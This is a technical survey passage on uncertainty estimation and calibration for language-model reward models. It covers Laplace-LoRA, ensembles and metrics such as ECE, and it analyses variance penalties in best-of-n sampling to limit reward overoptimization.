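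Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's output scores by one constant, often calibrated classifiers as well as the Bayesian methods did. For a reward model, it would leave the ranking of answers unchanged and provide no variance for individual answers, so it could not replace a posterior.

### What would carry over to reward models

Yang and colleagues fitted Laplace-LoRA to a reward model, but there appear to be no published tests of BLoB, TFB or Bayesian-LoRA on one. Lin and colleagues leave RLHF to future work. *RewardUQ* covers LoRA ensembles and a version of dropout for models that express rewards through their word probabilities.

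Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a reward model variationally, but they put the distribution on the probability that one answer beats another, not on the adapter weights. The model outputs a score and a confidence value for each answer, and the outputs for each pair define a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. They prove that the concentration of the loss-minimizing distribution for a training pair depends only on the prior and the weight of the KL term. The objective does not specifically make the distribution wider for unfamiliar answers.

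Using BLoB, TFB or Bayesian-LoRA for rewards would mean scoring each answer with several sampled adapters and taking the mean and variance, as with an ensemble. Best-of-16 with 10 sampled adapters requires 160 forward passes. If the scores are roughly normal, a variance estimated from 10 samples has a relative standard error of about 47%. It is better to use the same sampled adapters for every candidate, so that shifts common to all the scores cancel when comparing answers.

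BLoB could also use a closed-form variance based on the gradient of the reward:

$$v(x,y) \approx \sum_{ij} \Omega_{ij}^2 \left(\frac{\partial r(x,y)}{\partial A_{ij}}\right)^2$$

Linearizing the network takes one backward pass and keeps the score at the mean weights. But BLoB learns its variances by running the full network with sampled weights, so sampling matches how it was trained. Linearizing is the better match for Laplace-LoRA, because its curvature is computed for the linearized model.

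Sampling can change the ranking even without a penalty. For BLoB, a second-order expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \approx r_M(x,y) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{ij} \Omega_{ij}^2\, \frac{\partial^2 r(x,y)}{\partial A_{ij}^2}$$

where r_M is the score at the mean weights. Suppose two answers score 2.0 and 1.8 there, and the corrections are −0.3 and +0.1. The averages are then 1.7 and 1.9, so the second answer wins. TFB can change the ranking in the same way, even though it keeps the original adapter as its mean. BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA also learn different mean weights from ordinary training, which can change the ranking before any sampling.

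Random variation between sampled adapters could also change which response has the higher average reward. If the gap between two rewards has a standard deviation of 1 across adapters, its average over 10 adapters has a standard error of 0.32. An experiment on overoptimization would therefore need to test the averaged scores with and without an uncertainty penalty, to separate the benefit of better scores from the benefit of penalizing uncertainty.

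## How well calibrated the variances are

A developer can check a reward model's uncertainty estimates in three ways. When the model gives an answer a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators should choose it about 70% of the time. A 95% interval around a predicted reward should contain the true reward about 95% of the time. And the variance should be larger for scores that are more likely to be badly wrong.

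A model can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose it assigns every score a standard deviation of 1, but the actual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for familiar answers and 1.4 for unfamiliar ones. If the two kinds are equally common, about 92% of its two-standard-deviation intervals contain the true score, close to the expected 95%, but the variance doesn't help to tell the two kinds apart. Another model with the same errors might assign standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.14. It would rank the two kinds correctly by uncertainty, but only 16% of its intervals would contain the true score.

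The second model is more useful for guarding against overoptimization. A developer who subtracts k standard deviations from each reward can correct for error bars that are all ten times too narrow by choosing a larger k, but no k can correct for error bars that are the same for every answer.

### Measuring probabilities and intervals

Expected calibration error (ECE) tests the preference probabilities. It sorts n predictions into bins by predicted probability, then compares the average prediction in each bin, p̄_m, with the observed frequency, f_m:

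$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|f_m - \bar p_m\big|$$

Suppose a reward model predicts the outcomes of 400 comparisons. In 100 of them it gives one response a 90% chance of winning, and that response wins 75% of the time. In the other 300 it gives one response a 60% chance, and that response wins 62% of the time. The gaps are 15 and 2 percentage points, so the ECE is ¼ × 15 + ¾ × 2 = 5.25%.

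Preference datasets list the preferred answer first, so without a correction the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* adds a flipped copy of each comparison with the opposite label. On the resulting dataset, a reward model that gives every answer the same score has an ECE of zero, because it always predicts 50% and is right half the time, so researchers usually report accuracy or negative log-likelihood (NLL) alongside ECE.

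Intervals are harder to test because nobody observes the true reward. *RewardUQ* instead measures how far the observed frequencies exceed its upper bounds on the preference probabilities. With ū_m as the average upper bound in a bin, the expected bound calibration error (EBCE) is

$$\mathrm{EBCE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\max\big(f_m - \bar u_m,\, 0\big)$$

A bin that holds a quarter of the predictions, with an average upper bound of 70% and an observed frequency of 78%, adds 2 percentage points to the error for upper bounds. If the observed frequency were 65%, the bin would add nothing. The error for lower bounds is identical because of the flipped copies.

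EBCE never penalizes wide intervals, so bounds of 0% and 100% score perfectly. It can also penalize narrow ones only lightly. With zero-width intervals, EBCE is half of ECE, because flipping matches every overestimate with an equal underestimate and only the underestimates count. A reward model with an ECE of 2% would therefore have an EBCE of 1% without any error bars.

To combine accuracy with uncertainty, *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two answers' reward intervals don't overlap. If T predictions are right and F are wrong, and C_T and C_F of these are confident, the ranking score is

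$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}$$

A reward model that gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident about 40 of those and 4 of its 20 mistakes, has a ranking score of 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37. Shrinking all its intervals to zero would make every prediction confident and raise the score to 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40, even though the original intervals marked 16 of the 20 mistakes as uncertain. A high ranking score can therefore come mostly from accuracy. Comparing it with the same model's score without intervals would show how much the uncertainty estimates contribute.

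### Laplace-LoRA on multiple-choice questions

Most of the evidence on Laplace-LoRA's calibration comes from classifiers. Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six commonsense question sets: two sizes of Winogrande, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. They compared Laplace-LoRA with dropout, an average over the last three checkpoints of one training run, and an ensemble of three separately trained adapters. The table gives accuracy, ECE and NLL for four of the six sets after 5,000 training steps, with λ chosen by marginal likelihood.

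| Method | Winogrande, small | Winogrande, medium | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 67.4%, 31.2%, 3.15 | 73.4%, 23.0%, 1.51 | 84.7%, 13.4%, 1.26 | 78.7%, 16.1%, 0.99 |
| Dropout | 67.8%, 29.4%, 2.81 | 73.2%, 22.2%, 1.41 | 85.0%, 12.4%, 1.11 | 79.5%, 15.0%, 0.95 |
| Three checkpoints | 67.4%, 29.7%, 2.58 | 73.6%, 17.4%, 0.87 | 85.8%, 9.8%, 0.80 | 79.1%, 12.4%, 0.76 |
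| Three adapters | 68.0%, 24.7%, 2.46 | 75.0%, 17.9%, 1.18 | 85.8%, 9.9%, 0.83 | 79.3%, 13.3%, 0.87 |
| Laplace, output layer's adapter only | 67.4%, 22.8%, 0.98 | 73.4%, 22.6%, 1.45 | 84.7%, 11.6%, 0.87 | 78.7%, 15.8%, 0.97 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 67.3%, 2.1%, 0.60 | 73.4%, 7.4%, 0.63 | 85.1%, 5.4%, 0.49 | 78.9%, 6.4%, 0.65 |

The ordinary fine-tuned model was badly overconfident. Using the posterior over all adapters removed most of this overconfidence with almost no change in accuracy. It also gave the lowest NLL on every dataset except BoolQ, where ordinary fine-tuning was already fairly well calibrated and the checkpoint average had a slightly lower NLL.

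The last-layer version did much worse here, with an average NLL of 0.97 over all six sets, compared with 0.60 for the all-adapter version and 1.76 for ordinary LoRA. But much of the gap between the two versions came from the choice of λ. When Yang and colleagues tuned λ on a held-out fifth of the training data, the average ECE was 5.4% for the last layer and 4.8% for all adapters. Temperature scaling, tuned on the same data, had an average ECE of 6.4%.

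Temperature scaling comes close on ECE because ECE mostly measures the overall level of confidence. The formula for averaging a preference probability over the posterior divides the score gap by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the gap. If v were the same for every comparison, this would be exactly temperature scaling. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that the variance is larger where the model is more likely to be wrong.

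Tests on unfamiliar questions are more relevant to overoptimization. Yang and colleagues took models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA's elementary science questions and tested them on similar questions from the two ARC sets and on different kinds of questions from computer science, engineering, law and health exams. The table shows the average ECE for each group.

| Method | Two ARC sets | Four exam subjects |
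|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 19.0% | 35.5% |
| Three adapters | 16.0% | 31.5% |
| Laplace, output layer's adapter only | 18.1% | 34.3% |
| Laplace, all adapters | 7.5% | 21.0% |

The posterior over all adapters was again the best, but its ECE nearly tripled from the similar questions to the distant ones. Its average NLL on the exams was 1.54, worse than the 1.39 it would have scored by giving each of the four options a 25% chance. Its error bars were still much too narrow, though wider than the alternatives'.

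Laplace-LoRA was less consistent in later tests. Wang and colleagues ran their own implementation on the same base model, with one set of training settings for all six tasks. Its ECE was 4% on the small Winogrande set but 33% on ARC-Easy. Because accuracy on ARC-Easy was 80%, overconfidence can account for at most 20 of those 33 points. At least 13 must come from underconfidence, which Samplawski and colleagues also observed. Training failed on ARC-Challenge until Wang and colleagues used separate settings for that task.

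*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B. Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE than ordinary LoRA on all six tasks (4% against 17% on the small Winogrande set, for example). But its NLL was higher on OpenBookQA (0.94 against 0.61) and ARC-Easy (1.04 against 0.46). The ARC-Easy result is strange, because a model with 91% accuracy and an ECE of 5% would normally have a much lower NLL.

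### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ*, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in February 2026, is the broadest calibration study of actual reward models. It compares four sources of uncertainty:

| Method | What produces the spread | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace posterior over the reward head | 32 billion parameters |
| MLP heads | 20 small neural networks reading the same features | 32 billion |
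| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters of rank 16, each with its own head | 4 billion |
| DPO dropout | 20 random dropout masks before the output layer | 4 billion |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the answer-writing model directly on comparisons. It has no reward head, and its reward for an answer is based on how much training has raised that answer's probability. None of the four methods puts a Laplace posterior over adapters, so the study provides no evidence about Laplace-LoRA.

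The two ensembles need an extra term in their training loss because the ordinary loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a member's scores. Without the extra term, the members' scores can drift apart, which inflates their spread. The researchers penalized the sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which keeps every member's scores centred near zero. A second penalty keeps each member close to its own random starting weights, so that the members stay different from one another.

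The base models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are versions of Qwen3 already tuned for reward modelling on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training comparisons. They ruled out settings with an ECE above 5% or an EBCE above 1%, then chose the remaining setting with the highest ranking score. They also trained each method on Skywork's preference data (77,000 comparisons) and the data for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). Finally, they tested the methods on RewardBench, a public benchmark covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

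The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it trailed the MLP heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian and MLP heads can't change the features they receive, and they did much better with Skywork, a tuned base. With a general-purpose base, they fell behind the LoRA ensemble and DPO dropout, which can adapt the features. Most earlier studies used general-purpose bases, and the researchers suggest that many would have got better results with a tuned one.

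With a tuned base, the posterior covers only the new head and the new comparisons, so it leaves out any uncertainty that remains from the 26 million earlier comparisons. These metrics don't capture this drawback.

Calibration differed less between methods. ECE usually stayed below 10% and EBCE below 4%. The clearest exception was the MLP ensemble on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model, where EBCE rose sharply. The ranking score improved by smaller amounts as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The smallest models gave many probabilities close to 50%, and their probabilities further from 50% were slightly overconfident.

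These figures don't show which method produces the most accurate variance, because the researchers scaled the intervals differently. The intervals extended two standard deviations either side of the reward for the MLP heads and DPO dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. For a normal distribution, the wider intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time and the narrower ones 38%. A developer who copied the Bayesian head but used two standard deviations would get intervals four times as wide as the study's, and a different EBCE and ranking score.

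*RewardUQ* also did not optimize any policy against its reward models. This was deliberate, to keep the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the many other factors that affect reinforcement learning. The study therefore covers answers from a fixed benchmark, not answers that a policy found by searching for high rewards.

### Does the variance find the mistakes?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble predicts a reward model's errors. They fine-tuned models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons of text summaries. Each ensemble member started from the same pretrained model, was given a new random final layer, and trained on a random half of the data. The ensemble's combined preference probabilities were well calibrated.

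To measure the errors, they needed the true probability of each choice, so they trained one model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They used that model to label data for new ensembles, then compared how much each ensemble's members disagreed on a pair of summaries with the ensemble's error on that pair. The rank correlation was never above 0.36, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. It rose only modestly with more members or larger models.

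In a test with 4,096 labels, choosing which comparisons to label by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that separately pretrained reward models disagree more than those with shared pretraining, which fits this explanation.

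A Laplace posterior gets its variance from curvature rather than differences between training runs, so this result may not apply to it. But the posterior also relies on a single pretrained model. The only comparable check in the studies above is the noise experiment by Ono and colleagues, which measured how stable an answer's advantage was, not how wrong its score was. Repeating the 2022 experiment with Laplace-LoRA would take little compute and would test the property an uncertainty penalty depends on most.

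### Answers chosen for their high scores

Held-out comparisons mostly contain ordinary answers, whereas best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favor answers with extreme scores. A group of answers can be too rare to affect the calibration error and still make up most of the highest-scoring answers.

In the earlier toy calculation, unfamiliar answers are worse than familiar ones but have much larger scoring errors. If only 1% of a policy's answers are unfamiliar, about 2% of random pairs include one, so even completely wrong probabilities for those pairs could add at most 2 percentage points to ECE. But in best-of-1,000 with ten unfamiliar candidates, one of the ten wins about 63% of the time.

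Selection also biases the winner's score when there is only one kind of answer, even though the average error over all candidates is zero. When quality and scoring error vary equally, half of the winner's score is error, which was about 1.25 points for the best of 16 in the earlier example. The overstatement is 2.3 points for the best of 1,000, according to a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026).

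In principle, a Bayesian posterior solves this problem. If the prior and likelihood are correct, each answer's expected quality given the data equals its posterior mean, including the answer with the highest mean. In the example, the posterior would halve every score, so the winner's score would be right on average. Linearized Laplace does not correct the winner's score, because its posterior mean is the original score.

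*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that even unlimited data may not help. In its example, a decision-maker picks a setting t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly until t is close to 1, then drops to zero. A straight line fitted to the data is almost perfectly accurate overall, and therefore well calibrated, but it predicts the best outcome at t = 1, where the true outcome is zero. If the drop begins at t = 0.99 and the best possible outcome is 1, the line predicts 0.995 at t = 1, even though its mean squared error over the whole range is only 0.003.

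If t is the length of an answer, the line behaves like the proxy reward model in Gao and colleagues' example, which overrates very long answers. With unlimited data, a Bayesian posterior over the line's slope would have almost no width, so the posterior variance at t = 1 would be almost zero despite the line's error there. The error comes from assuming a straight line, and the posterior covers only uncertainty about the slope.

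Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities, in a setting where no policy could raise employment above what random assignment achieved. A standard evaluation based on predicted outcomes still estimated gains of about 60%.

The direct way to check calibration under selection is to measure it on the answers the policy produces during optimization. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this for a language-model judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge estimates the probability that the final answer to a maths problem is correct, so they could check its estimates against an answer key. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers from four other models, then left it unchanged while Qwen3-1.7B trained against it for 100 steps.

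Across the 25,600 answers generated during training, the judge's ECE was 7.4%, and its average probability stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. So a judge can stay calibrated through at least a short period of optimization. But when training used only problems that the policy usually failed, the judge's average probability was 28%, while true accuracy was 17%. Its ranking of the answers worsened less, with a correct answer outranking a wrong one 89% of the time, compared with 96% on the full training set.

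The judge outputs a probability with no posterior variance, and maths answers are easier to check than most of what reward models score. Still, *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found similar overconfidence on hard problems in reward models that grade the steps of a solution. These models overestimated the chance of success more when the problems were harder or a weaker model wrote the solution. A calibration figure therefore applies only to the mix of problems and answer-writing models it was measured on.

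### When the labels share a bias

A posterior variance describes how precisely the comparisons determine the weights. If the annotators share a bias, more comparisons determine the biased weights more precisely. The expected squared error of a score has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{score} - \text{true quality})^2\big] \approx v(x,y) + \text{bias}(x,y)^2$$

The variance v(x, y) falls roughly in proportion to 1/N wherever the new comparisons are informative. The bias term doesn't fall at all.

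*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) indicates how large the effect could be. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork preference data, one of the three training sets in *RewardUQ*, when only one answer used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

Suppose, for illustration, that lists add nothing to true quality and the pairs don't differ in any other way. A reward head trained on these choices would give lists a bonus of about 0.64 points, the log odds of 65.5%. With λ = 1, the posterior standard deviation of that bonus changes with the number of comparisons as follows:

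| Comparisons that differ in formatting | Estimated bonus | Standard deviation | Distance from the true value of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 3 standard deviations |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.021 | 30 standard deviations |

The posterior accurately estimates what these annotators would choose, but the developer mistakenly reads it as an estimate of quality. Held-out comparisons won't reveal the problem because they carry the same bias, so a reward model that perfectly reproduces the annotators' habits has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

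Some of the preference for lists probably reflects what people like. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and asked people which version they preferred. The preferences of four reward models trained on the Skywork data differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of cases for formatting, but in more than half for vagueness and unnecessary jargon. In training pairs where only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer just 54.4% of the time, so a slight imbalance in the labels may be enough to give a reward model a strong preference.

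*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that long answers are overrepresented among the preferred answers in preference datasets, and that RLHF amplifies even a slight skew towards length. All five reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026) favoured answers that agreed with the user, though the four newer ones did so much less than the oldest.

Finding such a bias requires evidence from outside the original labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which they marked the answer with the exaggerated feature as worse. This reduced the average disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%.

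## Penalizing variance in best-of-n sampling

A posterior variance can't expose a bias that all the labels share, but it can count against answers whose scores rest on few comparisons. The simplest way to use it in best-of-n sampling is to subtract a penalty from each candidate's score before picking the highest. In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested one penalty proportional to the standard deviation and another proportional to the variance:

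$$\tilde r_{\text{std}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - k\sqrt{v(x,y)}, \qquad \tilde r_{\text{var}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - k\,v(x,y)$$

Here v(x, y) is the predictive variance and k is the penalty coefficient. Setting k to zero gives ordinary best-of-n. The paper's later version swaps the labels of the two scores, using the subscript "var" for the one with the square root and "std" for the other, so the formulas are more reliable than the subscripts.

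### What k means in each rule

In the earlier two-feature example, answer A scores 2.0 with a variance of 0.19. Answer B scores 2.5 with a variance of 12.9, because few comparisons tested the feature it depends on. The penalties change their scores as follows:

| k | A, standard-deviation rule | B, standard-deviation rule | A, variance rule | B, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
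| 0.1 | 1.96 | 2.14 | 1.98 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.56 | −1.09 | 1.81 | −10.4 |

The choice switches from B to A once k exceeds 0.5/(3.59 − 0.44) ≈ 0.16 under the standard-deviation rule, or 0.5/(12.9 − 0.19) ≈ 0.04 under the variance rule. At k = 0.1, the standard-deviation rule therefore picks B and the variance rule picks A.

In the standard-deviation rule, k is the number of standard deviations subtracted from the mean reward. If the posterior is accurate and Gaussian, k = 1.64 gives a score that the true reward has a 95% chance of exceeding. In the variance rule, k multiplies the variance, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If a developer multiplied every reward by 10, the means and standard deviations would grow 10-fold and the variances 100-fold. The standard-deviation rule would still switch to a different response at k = 0.16, but the variance rule would now switch at k =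 0.004, a tenth of its previous value.

The right k also depends on the prior precision λ. If a developer cut λ by a factor of 10, k would have to be 10 times smaller in the variance rule, and about 3 times smaller in the standard-deviation rule, to keep the same penalty where there are no data. A value of k that works for one reward model may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

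Hahami and colleagues derive the variance rule from a Gaussian posterior, with k set by the KL coefficient β. They point out that when the variance comes from an ensemble, a large k can push the penalized score below every member's score.

Either rule can reject an answer that is almost certainly better. Suppose one answer has a mean reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, another has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and their errors are independent. The first has a 97% chance of being better, but the variance rule with k = 1 scores them 1 and 3 and returns the second. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) raises a similar objection to using the standard deviation alone, and instead measures how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers.

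### Uncertainty that all the candidates share

Uncertainty that shifts all the candidates' scores together, such as an uncertain bias in the reward head, weakens the standard-deviation rule. The reason is that

$$\sqrt{v_B} - \sqrt{v_A} = \frac{v_B - v_A}{\sqrt{v_B} + \sqrt{v_A}}$$

For any two answers, the standard-deviation rule is therefore equivalent to a variance rule with coefficient k/(√v_B + √v_A). Adding the same variance to both answers increases the denominator but leaves v_B − v_A unchanged.

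The uncertain bias in the earlier example added 100 to both variances. This raises the k at which the standard-deviation rule switches to A from 0.16 to 0.81, while the variance rule still switches at 0.04. If unfamiliar prompts have more shared uncertainty, the standard-deviation rule with a fixed k has the least effect on those prompts, where a penalty may matter most.

Under the variance rule, the shared uncertainty cancels exactly only if it is uncorrelated with the answer-specific uncertainty. Otherwise the variance also includes twice their covariance. With a shared standard deviation of 10, an answer-specific standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.1, this extra term is 2, which is double the answer-specific variance. Measuring each candidate against a reference answer, as described earlier, avoids the problem under both rules.

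Each ensemble member's scores have an arbitrary zero point, which causes a similar problem. Eisenstein and colleagues note that these arbitrary zero points also make the minimum or median of the members' scores meaningless.

### Estimating the results for every n

To see when overoptimization sets in, researchers need the average gold reward of best-of-n for many values of n. Drawing new answers for each n would be wasteful. Coste and colleagues and Yang and colleagues instead drew one large set of n_max answers per prompt and reused it. They sorted the answers from lowest to highest by the score used for selection, and computed

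$$R(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{n_{\max}} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{n_{\max}}{n}}\; r_{\text{gold}}(x, y_i)$$

for each prompt, then averaged over prompts. The fraction is the probability that answer i has the highest score in a random subset of size n. For that to happen, the subset must include answer i, and its other n − 1 answers must all come from the i − 1 ranked below it. The formula averages over every possible subset, which makes the estimate unbiased.

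Suppose four answers have gold rewards of 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1, listed in increasing order of proxy reward. Across the six possible pairs, best-of-2 selects the second answer once, the third twice and the fourth three times. The estimated gold reward for best-of-2 is therefore (0.6 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1)/6 = 0.45. The estimates for n = 1, 3 and 4 are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, so the estimate rises until n = 2 and then falls.

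The estimate is noisiest at the largest n, which is also where overoptimization is worst. When n = n_max, only one subset is possible, so the estimate uses a single answer per prompt. Estimates for nearby values of n rely on mostly the same answers, so the curve can be smooth even if the estimates are imprecise.

Researchers usually plot these estimates against the KL formula for best-of-n given earlier. To derive that formula, let u be the fraction of the policy's answers that a given answer outscores. For a random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so

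$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The first version of the paper by Yang and colleagues has a plus sign in place of the minus, which would give 10.4 nats instead of 8.4 at n = 12,500. The formula is only an upper bound in general, because its derivation assumes that no two answers tie. For example, a policy that always wrote the same answer would have a true divergence of zero at every n.

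The formula doesn't depend on which score ranks the answers, so penalized and ordinary best-of-n have the same nominal KL divergence at the same n. A variance penalty changes which answers are selected, but by this measure it doesn't keep the selection closer to the policy.

### The Laplace-LoRA experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the penalties on the Pythia-70M reward model described earlier, with the same policy and gold model. The policy generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 validation prompts from AlpacaFarm, and the gold model scored the selected answers. Coste and colleagues, who used nearly the same design, estimated that generating and scoring a set of this size takes about 700 hours on an A100 GPU.

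They compared four ways of scoring the candidates, using k = 1, 3, 5 and 10 in the main experiments. The paper reports the results as curves of normalized scores:

| Score used for selection | Gold reward of the winners |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | Rose at first, then fell at large n |
| Single model with Laplace penalty | Considerably better than the single model |
| Mean of an ensemble | Significantly better than the single model |
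| Mean of an ensemble with Laplace penalty | Better than the ensemble mean |

The penalty grew with n, as it should if the variance is useful and the highest scores increasingly come from unfamiliar answers. The two rules performed similarly, though the variance rule may have been slightly better at smaller n. The paper plots the penalized single model and the plain ensemble in separate figures and doesn't discuss which was better.

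In an appendix, Yang and colleagues raised k as high as 30. This hurt the standard-deviation rule more than the variance rule, which they describe as more robust. But the same k doesn't produce the same penalty in both rules. If two answers have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, then at k = 30 their penalties differ by 6 points under the standard-deviation rule and only 2.4 points under the variance rule. The difference is smaller under the variance rule whenever the two standard deviations add up to less than 1. The variance rule could therefore have seemed more robust just because the variances were small.

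The results are encouraging, but they come from one very small reward model. The single model's gold reward fell only at a very large n, so the experiment is weaker evidence about best-of-16 or best-of-64. Yang and colleagues didn't compare the Laplace variance with a simpler penalty, such as one on answer length. Longer answers could have larger variances because more tokens contribute to the gradient, so part of the benefit might come from favouring shorter answers.

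The same gold model labelled the training comparisons and evaluated the winners. This removes any shared annotator bias and leaves mainly errors from limited data and the proxy's small size. Posterior variance is designed to detect errors from limited data, so the setup favours it.

The gold scores also show which k worked best, but a developer wouldn't have them. The paper plots every k it tried, which makes selective reporting less of a concern, but it doesn't test how to choose k in advance. A stricter test would be to choose k on one set of prompts and report results on another, preferably with a different judge.

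### Adding a Laplace penalty to an ensemble

For the penalized ensemble, Yang and colleagues trained several reward models with different random seeds and fitted a Laplace posterior to each. The paper doesn't give the number of members. If member i gives an answer a score rᵢ with variance vᵢ, and all K members are independent, their average has the distribution

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i \quad\text{with variance}\quad v_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} v_i$$

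The standard-deviation rule then subtracts k√v_ind from the average score, and the variance rule subtracts kv_ind.

This formula has two problems. If all K members have the same variance v, the result is v/K, so training more members on the same comparisons could shrink the penalty almost to zero. The formula also includes only the members' variances, so it leaves out disagreement between their scores.

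The members aren't really independent sources of evidence, because they all learn from the same labels. If annotators happened to choose a worse answer several times, every member's score would move in the same wrong direction. When each pair of members has errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

For five members, this is 0.2v if the errors are independent but 0.84v if the correlation is 0.8.

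A Bayesian way to combine the members is to treat them as K equally plausible posteriors. Picking one at random and then drawing a reward from it gives a mixture of Gaussians. By the law of total variance, its variance is

$$v_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} v_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The first term is the average uncertainty within each member, and the second is the disagreement between them. Suppose five members each report a variance of 1. They all give answer E a score of 2, but give answer F scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4:

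| | Answer E | Answer F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 2 | 2 |
| Variance assuming independence | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Disagreement alone | 0 | 2 |
| Total variance | 1 | 3 |
| Score under the variance rule, k = 0.5, assuming independence | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Score under the variance rule, k = 0.5, using total variance | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The independence formula can't separate E from F, although the members agree completely on one and strongly disagree on the other.

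The total variance may instead overstate the uncertainty by counting some of it twice. In directions that the comparisons barely constrain, training leaves the adapter weights close to their random starting values. Those directions make the members' scores differ, and each member's Laplace posterior also assigns them a large variance. An experiment could check for this by comparing penalties based on the average member variance, the disagreement between members, and the sum of the two.

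The independence formula also makes it harder to compare a single penalized model with a penalized ensemble. If all the members have similar variances, a five-member ensemble with k = 5 gets about the same variance penalty as a single model with k = 1. The ensemble results show that adding a Laplace penalty to the mean helped, but the penalty was weaker than a single model would get with the same k.

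The more obvious alternative is to penalize the ensemble's disagreement without Laplace. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but Coste and colleagues had already done so with five fully fine-tuned reward models, also built on Pythia-70M. They subtracted half the variance between members from the mean score and saw no overoptimization up to n = 12,500. Final gold reward was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, or about 75% higher when they flipped a quarter of the training labels.

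With the flipped labels, the plain ensemble mean did overoptimize, so noisy labels are a particularly useful setting for comparing Laplace variance with ensemble disagreement. Yang and colleagues describe no such noise in their training data, and their only ensemble baseline was the plain mean.

### Tests of other uncertainty penalties

There appears to be no published replication of the Laplace-LoRA experiment with a larger reward model. The closest recent work is *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025), which studies a reward head with fixed features. It chooses the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. This is the standard-deviation rule with k set by the confidence level, for example 1.96 for the lower end of a 95% interval.

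Liu and colleagues derive their variance from large-sample statistics instead of a prior, and their model also estimates each annotator's reliability. If all annotators were equally reliable, the standard large-sample covariance for the head would be the inverse of the data part of H, the same as last-layer Laplace with λ = 0. They prove that the expected shortfall from the best candidate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. They also report better results than ordinary best-of-n in several settings.

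But their proof requires the comparisons to vary in every feature direction, because without a prior, a direction with no data would have infinite variance. The theory therefore doesn't cover answers that depend on something annotators never tested, and those answers are one of the main reasons to want a penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested several ways of combining the scores of five reward models trained on human preferences, including subtracting one standard deviation from the mean, with n up to 64. Ensembles chose better answers than single reward models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs. But they did not correct errors that all the members made, such as overrating assistant answers with a formulaic structure.

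Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a different penalty on problems with known answers, so they needed no gold model. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for ordinary answers and used its squared prediction error as the uncertainty. They trained it only on the policy's own answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without preference labels.

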